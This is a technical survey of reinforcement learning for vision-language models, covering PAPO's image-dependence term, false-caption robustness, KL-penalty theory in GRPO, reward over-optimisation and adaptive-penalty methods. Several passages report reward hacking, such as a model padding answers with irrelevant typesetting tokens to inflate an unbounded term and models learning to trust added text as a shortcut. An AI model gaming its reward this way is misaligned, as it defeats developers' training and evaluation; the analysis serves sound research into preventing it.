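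The researchers add the term $\gamma(\rho-\log\rho-1)$ to the training objective and describe it as a KL divergence. It resembles the KL penalty, but that penalty is subtracted, and this term compares the model with itself when given a damaged image. If hiding the image makes no difference, $\rho$ is 1 and the term is zero. The model generates each response only once, from the full image, but the extra computation lengthened a training step for the 7B model from 259 to 367 seconds.

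Average accuracy on tasks that truly require the image rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4% with PAPO at its higher weight. On the other tasks it rose from 62.5% to 63.5%. This pattern would be expected if the term works as intended, but three quarters of the gain on the visual tasks came from one benchmark on counting objects in synthetic scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The researchers also counted 30.5% fewer perception errors.

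The term has no upper limit, and the policy learned to exploit this. With $\gamma$ at 0.02 and no further safeguard, the 7B model began filling its responses with irrelevant tokens, such as fragments of typesetting code around an answer of 29. These tokens had very different probabilities with and without the mask, so they raised the term while the reward for correct answers collapsed. With $\gamma$ at 0.04, the 3B model collapsed too, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% under ordinary GRPO.

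The printed formula helps explain how so few tokens could have such an effect. Its ratio is the inverse of the one in GRPO's KL penalty. A token that the full image makes a hundred times more likely adds 94 before weighting, whereas the penalty's version of the formula would give 3.6. The term also grows when $\rho$ falls below 1, which happens when the masked image makes the text more likely. If the code follows the printed formula, the model gains from any large difference between its probabilities with the full image and with the masked one, regardless of what the text says about the image. The keyword evidence reward had a similar fault, since a model could earn it by mentioning visible objects without describing them correctly.

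Hacking was more likely in the larger model, with a higher weight $\gamma$, or when the mask covered the whole image. An early sign was that the policy's output became more random with both the full and the masked image. The researchers therefore tried penalising that randomness, measured as entropy. Penalising it only for the masked image delayed the collapse. Penalising it for the full image prevented the collapse, as did penalising it for both or strengthening the ordinary KL penalty. The double entropy penalty gave the best average accuracy, 61.7%, compared with 61.1% for the single one and 60.4% for the stronger KL penalty. However, at $\gamma=0.04$ the model collapsed even with both entropy penalties.

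Gao and colleagues still reward the model for responding differently when image patches are hidden, but they add a penalty for responding differently when the image has only harmless noise. They also penalise entropy on both altered images. Across ten mathematical and medical benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.4% accuracy with GRPO, 67.2% with PAPO and 69.7% with the new method. The masking part alone reached 68.1% and the noise part alone 67.0%.

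The right amount of damage depends on the type of image. The best settings were 60% of patches hidden with strong noise for mathematical diagrams, and 20% hidden with mild noise for medical images. Noise that leaves a triangle recognisable can hide small signs of disease, and a model that has to ignore the noise might learn to ignore those signs too. Higher accuracy on intact images is only indirect evidence that a model uses them. A larger drop in accuracy when the image is blank would be more direct evidence.

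### When the text is wrong

Another way to test reliance on text is to keep the image unchanged and add a false caption. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, which accompanies the CVPR 2026 workshop version of the study by Zhao and colleagues, gives examples such as a caption that falsely claims there are five chairs when the question asks how many there are. All five open models lost accuracy with false captions, and adding a disclaimer that the caption might be wrong recovered part of the loss. Correct captions raised accuracy, but adding the disclaimer lowered it, so the models were responding to how confident the text sounded.

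Uncertainty does not explain the errors. When given an "I'm not sure" option, the models chose it for only 0.3% to 9.9% of questions with false captions, and accuracy tended to fall further. False text at the start of the reasoning had a larger effect on some models. With it, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "but I think" restored much of that probability, so the models could still find the right answer in the image, but the false text had overridden it.

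The closed models lost less accuracy, though they sometimes reinterpreted the image to match the text. For example, one treated a cooler as a bucket because the caption mentioned one.

Zhao and colleagues made a model more resistant to false captions by training it on questions with added text. Each spatial or counting question had a 10% chance each of coming with a false caption, a true caption, a false beginning to the response, or a true beginning. They included true text so that the model would not learn that added text is always wrong. False beginnings were still harmful after this training. A model can set a caption aside as someone else's claim, but it has to continue from a false beginning as if it had written it.

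When the researchers also rewarded consistency, the model learned to trust the added text as a shortcut, because true captions and true beginnings made reward easy to earn. GRPO may have made this worse. If a false beginning leads every response in a group to a wrong answer, the group has no effect on training. But when a true beginning helps only some of the responses, training reinforces the ones that followed it. The model would then learn to trust added text mainly from the cases where trusting it worked.

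These training results need repetition. The researchers found that changing the random seed sometimes altered the outcome more than changing the training data did.

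## What the KL penalty permits and prevents

The KL penalty has had opposite effects in the experiments so far. A stronger penalty stopped a 7B model from exploiting PAPO's image term, but Chen, Ge and colleagues got higher accuracy and more consistent reasoning when they removed the penalty. Deriving the policy that the penalised objective favours helps explain how both results are possible.

### The best policy under the penalty

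Take one question, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$. Without GRPO's normalisation, the objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

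Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the same result from the concavity of the objective. For any two responses, $Z$ cancels, as *GARDO* (2025) shows in a study of image-generating models:

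$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Two responses that earn the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other at any $\beta$, because the exponential is 1. Suppose the reference model gives the eight bicycle responses equal probability. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a response's odds by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the wrong answers have almost no probability and the five correct ones have about a fifth each. The share with sound reasoning rises from 25% to 40%. A larger $\beta$ gives a smaller share (37% at $\beta=0.5$), and 40% is the most that any value can give. The penalty depends only on how likely each response is under the two models, so it does not itself reward sound reasoning.

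The same property limits variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied how the penalty determines the distribution that training aims for. They conclude in the ICLR 2026 version that this target tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. A model that starts with one dominant way of reaching the right answer can therefore end with the same one, even if the optimiser works perfectly.

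### A rare sound path and a common shortcut

Suppose the reference model always either reasons soundly or takes a shortcut, and takes the shortcut 50 times as often. The table shows the best policy's odds of reasoning soundly rather than taking the shortcut, both when sound reasoning earns 0.2 more reward and when an error in the reward gives the shortcut that 0.2 advantage.

| $\beta$ | Sound reasoning earns 0.2 more | Shortcut earns 0.2 more |
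|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 to 18 | 1 to 136 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 370 |
| 0.04 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 7,400 |
| 0.02 | 440 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 million |

When the reward is correct, sound reasoning becomes more likely than the shortcut only if $\beta$ is below about 0.051. At values that low, a flawed reward can nearly eliminate sound reasoning. At $\beta=0.2$ the policy is better protected from a flawed reward, but it still takes the shortcut about 95% of the time when the reward is correct.

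The penalty restricts a move to sound reasoning much more than a move to the shortcut. Moving all the probability to a type of response that started at probability $q$ produces a divergence of $-\ln q$, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is 3.93 nats for sound reasoning and 0.02 for the shortcut, about 200 times less. A strong penalty therefore protects well against an exploit that the reference model almost never produces, such as irrelevant typesetting code, but poorly against a habit the model already has, which it also makes harder to replace.

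### Responses that training never samples

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which takes every possible response's reward into account. GRPO learns only from the responses it samples. A reasoning path with a probability of 1% has a 7.7% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight responses, whatever $\beta$ is, and a 47% chance in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. If a run shows the question ten times, with eight responses each time, and the path's probability doesn't change, there is a 45% chance that the path never appears. Lowering $\beta$ cannot reinforce a response that GRPO has not sampled, although training on similar questions may make that response more likely.

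Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general version of this limit for a simplified class of policies. Up to constant factors, the number of samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case is at least the smaller of two quantities:

$$\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$$

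The first, the coverage coefficient, is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. When sound reasoning earns 0.2 more in the example above, the coverage coefficient is 38 at $\beta=0.04$ and 2.6 at $\beta=0.2$. Fewer samples are needed under the stricter penalty only because the best policy is a smaller change. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of rewards an algorithm has to look up, but the number of samples still cannot fall below this bound.

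Researchers sometimes attribute the sampling limit to the KL penalty. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) argue in *SAGE* that the penalty keeps rare but correct reasoning rare in text-only models. They cite an earlier theorem that if a correct response's probability under the reference model is below a small threshold, it stays below that threshold after training. But the theorem assumes a limited number of samples, and its conclusion does not follow from the formula alone. If the only correct response had a reference probability of one in a million, the best policy at $\beta=0.04$ would produce it almost every time. The formula keeps a correct response rare only relative to more common responses that earn as much reward.

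Lee and colleagues multiply the reference probabilities in the penalty by a guide function, which raises the target for paths that the model has explored too little. If the guide value were five times as high for sound reasoning as for the shortcut, the odds in favour of sound reasoning at $\beta=0.04$ would rise from 3:1 to 15:1. In practice, they derive the guide from signs of rarity or uncertainty in the model's output, without using the reward, so it could favour a rare exploit as readily as a rare sound path.

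Clipping also limits how fast the policy can change. If a path's probability rises by 20% over each snapshot of the policy, the path needs 22 batches to grow from 1% to 50%, and it has to appear in every one. Clipping does not limit how far the policy can move in total, because the snapshot is updated along with the policy, whereas the reference model used for the KL penalty normally stays fixed.

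Training also tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which lowers their entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, and makes rare paths harder to sample. The KL penalty partly counteracts this, since its negative equals the entropy plus the policy's average log-probability under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because every response that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. That guarantee is weak in practice. If the odds of a sound response are 1 to 7,400, only about one in 900 groups of eight responses contains one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, so the penalty only counteracts the collapse without removing its cause, and it needs careful tuning.

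A rare reasoning path can also become rarer during training even when the optimal policy would use it more often. In the earlier example, sound reasoning started at 5% and a slightly less rewarded shortcut at 80%. At $\beta=0.04$, the optimal policy would reason soundly 43% of the time. But the penalty does nothing to stop the initial fall in sound reasoning, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference model. It starts to push the share back up only after the fall, when sound reasoning is less likely to be sampled.

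### Why GRPO's effective penalty varies

GRPO divides each reward by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ but does not divide the penalty, which changes the balance between them in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) therefore treats $\beta\sigma$ as the effective penalty coefficient. For a reward of 1 or 0, a $\beta$ of 0.04 has an effective value of 0.02 on a question that the model answers correctly half the time, 0.012 at 90% and 0.004 at 99%. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy settles on one kind of response, even if that response is an exploit.

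Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens over repeated rounds of GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. Let $\mu_n$ be the share of rewarded responses after round $n$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the share under the reference model. Then

$$\mu_n=\left[1+\frac{1-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{\mu_{n-1}(1-\mu_{n-1})+\delta}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

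where $\delta$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. Wherever this sequence settles, the success rate is higher than at the start, unless it started at 0 or 1. A question that the reference model never answers correctly stays at zero. The analysis omits the clip and assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses.

Mroueh also trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems with $\beta = 0.1$. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and questions that started at zero barely improved, as the theory predicts. But the formula also implies near-perfect success on almost every question whose starting rate was appreciably above zero, because at this $\beta$ each round multiplies the reference odds by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Unless most questions started at zero, the penalty does not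 explain the model's limited improvement. The likelier causes are limited sampling, a single pass through the data and imperfect transfer to new questions.

### Estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the responses they sample. For a token with $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the two usual estimates are

$$K_1=-\log \rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log \rho$$

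GRPO uses $K_3$. Both estimators give the correct divergence when averaged over the policy's own responses, but $K_3$ usually varies less and, unlike $K_1$, is never negative for a single token. If the policy has made a token ten times as likely, $K_1$ is 2.30 and $K_3$ is 1.40. If it has made the token a tenth as likely, $K_1$ is −2.30 and $K_3$ is 6.70.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that a correct estimate of the divergence does not always give a correct gradient. Changing the model's weights changes both the estimate for each sampled response and the probability of sampling that response. The true gradient includes both effects. If the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, the update captures only the change in probability. If the trainer puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it, as GRPO does, the update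 captures only the change in the estimate.

| Estimate | Placement | Average effect of the update | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Correct gradient of the divergence | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero, so it only adds noise | Unstable in some runs |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | Loss | Gradient of a different divergence | Stable |

$K_1$ works in the reward because the effect that this placement leaves out happens to average zero. $K_3$ in the loss acts like a penalty on the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, for each token. The intended penalty, the reverse KL divergence, averages over what the policy writes, whereas the forward one averages over what the reference model would write. (Vojnovic and Yun use the two names the other way round.)

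Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training two text-only models on mathematics problems. $K_1$ in the reward gave better results than $K_3$ in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on college science questions, so the advantage is not specific to unfamiliar tasks. Part of the difference between placements may arise because the same $\beta$ does not restrain the model equally under both. The runs also computed advantages with RLOO rather than GRPO.

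If a GRPO trainer subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward before normalising, it divides both by $\sigma$, so their balance no longer varies between questions.

### Where GRPO comes to rest

Vojnovic and Yun combined the normalised reward with GRPO's actual penalty and asked when the policy would stop changing. Ignoring the clip, every response that keeps a positive probability must satisfy

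$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid y]=\beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)$$

Responses with equal expected advantages still keep their reference odds, so GRPO's penalty cannot raise the odds of sound reasoning among them either. But the right-hand side never exceeds $\beta$, however far the policy has moved, whereas under the exact reverse divergence the opposing force keeps growing with the logarithm of the ratio.

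A correct answer in the bicycle group has an advantage of 0.77, about 19 times a $\beta$ of 0.04. The penalty cannot balance an advantage of that size, so the policy keeps moving until correct answers are so common that their advantage falls below 0.04. With large groups, the advantage reaches that level at a success rate of about 99.8%.

The results for the 1-to-50 example are just as lopsided if each kind of response always earns the same score and the groups are large:

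| $\beta$ | Higher reward | Odds from the exponential formula | Odds where GRPO stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Sound | 3 to 1 | 650 to 1 |
| 0.2 | Sound | 1 to 18 | 26 to 1 |
| 0.04 | Shortcut | 1 to 7,400 | 1 to 1.6 million |
| 0.2 | Shortcut | 1 to 136 | 1 to 65,000 |

Normalisation removes the size of the reward gap, so a gap of 0.002 would give the same final odds as one of 0.2. Vojnovic and Yun suggest that with a KL coefficient of 0.04, the default they cite for a widely used training library, the result may mostly reflect the reward. But these are end points, and a real run with groups of eight may stop long before reaching them.

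### Protection against a flawed reward

The standard argument for the penalty is that a learned reward is most accurate on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that stays near the reference model should encounter fewer of the reward's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) supported this argument with experiments on over-optimisation, in which optimising a proxy reward lowers performance on the true objective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that Gao and colleagues found true performance starts to fall if the policy diverges too far from the reference model.

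Kwa and colleagues show that whether a small divergence guarantees a good result depends on how often extreme values occur. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error, the average reward can rise this way without any gain in true utility. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

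For example, suppose a reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Getting the same gain from rewards above a million requires about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding $x$ is instead $e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

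The researchers also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the expected utility of the best policy grow without bound. They consider independence unlikely in practice. It would fail if a judge of visual reasoning overrated confident misreadings, because the error would then be largest where the reasoning is worst.

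They also examined two text-only reward models. One of them scored 16,000 passages from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found one that the chat model was extremely unlikely to write. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, though not against ordinary reward hacking.

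Most rewards in VLM training are bounded, which rules out the catastrophic case. But in the 1-to-50 example, a reward error of only 0.2 was enough for the shortcut to displace sound reasoning. GRPO's normalisation caps the effect of extreme rewards, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. PAPO's unbounded image term was outside the reward, so normalisation didn't cap it.

Later work tries to fix either the penalty or the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise extreme changes in probability more heavily. In one case, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount its reward exceeds a threshold, or by zero if the reward is below it. Extreme rewards then raise a response's probability linearly instead of exponentially,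 and for a broad class of reward distributions, fixing the divergence limits the average reward. Equally rewarded responses still keep their original odds relative to each other. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar responses, and reports that this makes the penalty unnecessary.

Neither change helps if the reference model is a poor standard. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses a reference model that has learned to imitate a trusted agent. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator is uncertain and gives some probability to actions the agent would never take, so a policy can adopt those actions while diverging only modestly from the imitator. Training the imitator on more data reduces this problem only very slowly. A VLM's reference model may already take visual shortcuts so often that the penalty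 hardly discourages them.

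## Experiments with weaker, stronger and adaptive KL penalties

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Some argue that it holds back learning by tying the policy to a model that cannot yet solve the problems. DAPO, the GRPO variant, has no KL term, and *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as giving up stability for exploration. Others argue that without the penalty the policy collapses onto whatever earns a high reward. Lee and colleagues call the penalty an anchor that prevents overfitting to sparse rewards and reduces reward hacking.

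Some recipes for vision-language models change the KL penalty during training. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that MM-Eureka trains without the penalty at first and adds it in a second stage, while OThink-MR1 increases it gradually.

### Four fixed penalties on geometry problems

In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at four values of β on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They classed a problem as easy if at least six of eight attempts succeeded, and as hard if at most two did. They also tested each model on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual ability. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

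| Training | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems | All problems | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 33.9 | 5.5 | 37.7 | 67.1 |
| β = 0 | 75.8 | 45.1 | 16.9 | 46.2 | 65.9 |
| β = 0.01 | 79.5 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| β = 0.02 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 7.8 | 41.4 | 67.4 |
| β = 0.05 | 79.6 | 46.3 | 6.9 | 44.1 | 69.2 |

As β rose, accuracy steadily fell on hard problems and rose on MM-Vet. Advocates of weaker penalties and advocates of stronger ones can therefore both cite this experiment. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no single β suits every question, because the model needs freedom to explore on hard questions and protection from forgetting on easy ones.

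The results for easy and medium problems follow a less consistent trend. On easy problems, accuracy was about six points lower at β = 0.02 than at 0.01, then recovered fully at 0.05. The penalty itself is unlikely to cause such a dip and recovery, so differences of several points between single runs may be due to chance. The trends on hard problems and MM-Vet are more credible because they hold across all four values of β.

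### Setting the penalty by difficulty

FAST-GRPO, the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this result, computes a new β for each question from the share $a$ of its responses that are correct:

$$\beta_q = 0.001 + 0.029\,a$$

FAST-GRPO sets the KL coefficient β to 0.001 for a question that the model never answers correctly and to 0.03 for one that it always answers correctly. GRPO already changes the balance between reward and penalty by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the effective coefficient βσ. With a fixed β, this coefficient is the same for a question with one right answer in eight as for a question with seven. Under the FAST-GRPO rule, counting only the reward for accuracy, it is 0.0015 for the first question and 0.0087 for the second, nearly six times as high.

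The full method also selects training questions and rewards suitable response lengths. With it, the 7B model scored 73.8% on MathVista, 30.6% on MathVision and 50.6% on MathVerse. Replacing the adaptive penalty with a fixed one lowered these scores by 1.8, 1.1 and 1.4 points, while removing data selection lowered them by between 2.2 and 3.9 points. The comparison between adaptive and fixed penalties also depends on the fixed β, whose value the researchers do not report. In the geometry experiment, lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 changed overall accuracy by 5.7 points.

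Hong and colleagues loosen the penalty for individual responses. In their method, APO, a wrong response always gets the full β. A correct one gets β multiplied by

$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

where $d$ is the share of wrong responses in the group. In a group of eight, a correct response keeps 91% of the penalty if seven are correct, 74% if four are, and 29% if it is the only one. APO discards groups in which every response is correct.

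They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 20,000 questions and compared the variants on two benchmarks:

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with a fixed penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with the adaptive penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |
| The same, plus a correction for length | 66.2 | 41.6 |

(The length correction strengthens the push against wrong responses that are longer than the average correct one.)

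On MathVista, the model without a penalty learned faster and led at most steps, but its accuracy later declined while that of the penalised model kept rising. It also did worse on general benchmarks, and its scores fluctuated more. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting. The final model, however, improved on general benchmarks during training, from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar and from 47.6% to 48.9% on MMMU.

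The exact form of the rule mattered, which makes the explanation less convincing. With $f(d)=1-d$, which loosens the penalty more in any mixed group of eight, peak accuracy on MathVista was 63.5%, slightly lower than with no penalty. A cubic version reached 64.6%. If the gain came mainly from loosening the penalty for rare successes, these versions should have done nearly as well. Choosing each run's peak on the benchmark used for testing also favours whichever run fluctuated upwards. The fixed-penalty run scored 69.4% on MathVista's statistical questions, below the untrained model's 73.8%, which is odd because the penalty is meant to preserve what the model can already do.

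On the hardest questions, where all eight responses are wrong, FAST-GRPO applies its weakest KL penalty while APO applies its strongest. Since both methods report gains, their results do not support a general rule that hard questions need a weak penalty.

### What a small penalty can hold back

A fixed KL penalty is unlikely to stop the policy from learning rare correct responses, as Hong and colleagues argue it does, because GRPO's penalty can subtract at most β from any advantage. For the only correct response in a group of eight, a β of 0.04 reduces the advantage by at most 1.5%, so loosening the penalty has almost no effect.

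The penalty has much more influence on habits that help only slightly. Suppose that in 10% of its responses the policy labels every angle before calculating, and that this raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 11%. The expected advantage is then about 0.03. In the idealised setting of Vojnovic and Yun, described in the previous section, GRPO would raise the share of responses with this habit to 74% at β = 0.01 but only to 21% at β = 0.05. Without a penalty, the share would approach 100%. Many such small improvements could account for the pattern on hard geometry problems, although nobody has tested this.

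The penalty limits small exploits in the same way. If a confident tone earns one undeserved extra point in a hundred, its frequency stops rising at the same 21%. A large exploit, such as a refusal phrase that nearly always earns the reward, has a much larger advantage, so a small β hardly slows it.

### Removing the penalty from text-only models

Lee and colleagues tested removing the penalty on a text-only model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with β set to 0.05 or zero. They also tried a forward KL penalty and their own method, SAGE, which reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function. The figures are percentages, averaged over three sets of competition-style problems.

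| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with a forward KL penalty | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| SAGE, best version | 28.4 | 72.9 |

Without the penalty, the model earned a substantially higher reward in training but scored slightly lower on the tests. Lee and colleagues call this severe overfitting to the reward. However, the test scores differ by only 0.8 and 1.3 points, and most of the differences on individual datasets are smaller than the spread across five seeds. The largest difference, on AMC23, amounts to about one of its 40 problems.

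The gap between training and test results may also have a less worrying cause, the difference in sampling temperature. The researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 1 in training and 0.3 in testing, and a lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. A policy that concentrates on its preferred answers will get a higher reward than other policies at a temperature of 1, but it loses much of this advantage at 0.3, where every policy does the same. The reward was based on matching known answers, so the result is at most weak evidence of reward hacking.

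As further evidence of collapse, Lee and colleagues report that gradients early in training averaged 0.018 without the penalty and 0.056 with it. They infer that the unpenalised policy had settled into a narrow region and stopped learning. But the penalty adds its own gradient, which enlarges the total whether or not the policy is learning anything useful.

The best version of SAGE increases the guide value at positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by entropy. Lee and colleagues present this as encouragement to explore. In their formula, though, the guide value depends only on the position, so it is the same for every next token there. If the trainer differentiates the usual GRPO estimate of the divergence, the average effect is to multiply the forward KL penalty at that position by the guide value. At their settings, an entropy of 2.2 nats would make the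 penalty 1.3 times as strong. On this derivation, SAGE may preserve alternative lines of reasoning by keeping the policy closer to the reference model where they branch.

Reasoning changed modestly. Among correct solutions to AIME problems, 3.3% used proof by contradiction with SAGE, compared with 0.8% with ordinary GRPO and 0.7% before training. These figures are approximate because a keyword search identified the proofs.

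### Loosening the penalty when accuracy is low

EXPO, another text-only method, sets one β for each batch. Lin and colleagues multiply a base value of 0.02 by

$$\frac{\tanh(\bar a)+1}{2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the batch's average accuracy. The result is 0.010 when every answer is wrong, 0.0146 at 50% accuracy and 0.0176 when every answer is right. A second component samples questions with middling success rates more often.

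They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and measured pass@32, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO reached 74.04%, GRPO with the adaptive penalty 75.16%, and GRPO with the new sampling 76.29%. GRPO with both reached 76.70%, so adding the adaptive penalty to the new sampling gained only 0.41 points.

Even the 1.12-point gain from the penalty alone is fragile. It came entirely from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 63.33% to 73.33%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Scores on two other benchmarks did not change, and scores on three fell.

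The comparison also cannot show that adaptation helped. EXPO's penalty is always weaker than the baseline's fixed 0.02, so a constant β of about 0.015 might have worked as well. Lin and colleagues did not run that control, or one with no penalty. Their result may simply mean that 0.02 was slightly too high for this task.

### Exploring without changing β

GRPO can learn only from differences between sampled responses, so another way to encourage exploration is to make those responses more varied. *NoisyGRPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding random noise to the image. It samples four responses to each question and draws a separate noise level for each response, from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (almost pure noise). The model answers from the noisy image, but the trainer computes the update with the clean one.

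This mismatch is harmful by itself. A response to a blurred chart may contain claims that the clean chart contradicts, yet GRPO reinforces the response if its answer is right. In the researchers' tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, adding noise without a correction produced a worse model than ordinary GRPO did.

Their correction treats a low noise level as a sign of good reasoning. Each response gets two scores, one from its reward and one from the clarity of its image (1 minus the noise level), and the trainer normalises both within the group. It then averages them, giving clarity the weight

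$$w=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\dfrac{\gamma}{\gamma+\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.01. Qiu and colleagues derive this as a Bayesian estimate, with the noise level as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They assume that clarity predicts quality more reliably when the rewards in a group vary more.

The weight can be surprisingly large. If half of the answers are right and the rewards are 1 or 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and clarity gets 72% of the weight. Here are the resulting advantages for an invented group:

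| Noise level | Answer | Advantage from reward alone | Advantage with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Right | +1.00 | +1.41 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | −1.00 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | Right | +1.00 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.41 |

The right answer from a badly blurred image gets a slightly negative advantage, which may be useful because such an answer is more likely to come from a guess or a visual shortcut. But the wrong answer from a fairly clear image gets a slightly positive advantage. The weight on clarity shrinks as the rewards in a group become more alike, and in the experiments it fell steadily during training.

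Qiu and colleagues measured reasoning quality as well as accuracy, using the MME-CoT benchmark. The 3B model's overall quality score was 36.2 with GRPO and 40.6 with NoisyGRPO, and the 7B model's was 46.8 and 47.7. On MMStar, GRPO slightly lowered both models' accuracy, while NoisyGRPO raised it by 2.8 points for the 3B model and 2.6 for the 7B model. The MMStar gains are probably overstated because the researchers also used that benchmark to choose their settings.

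The method depends on the noise hiding information needed for the answer. Accuracy on coarse perception, which needs little detail, fell slightly below that of the untrained models. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level is a misleading guide to quality in such tasks.

Another approach keeps a KL penalty but changes its target. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO gradually removed the rare uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning in text-only models. A general bonus for randomness did not help, because it also made irrelevant words more common, and training collapsed sooner.

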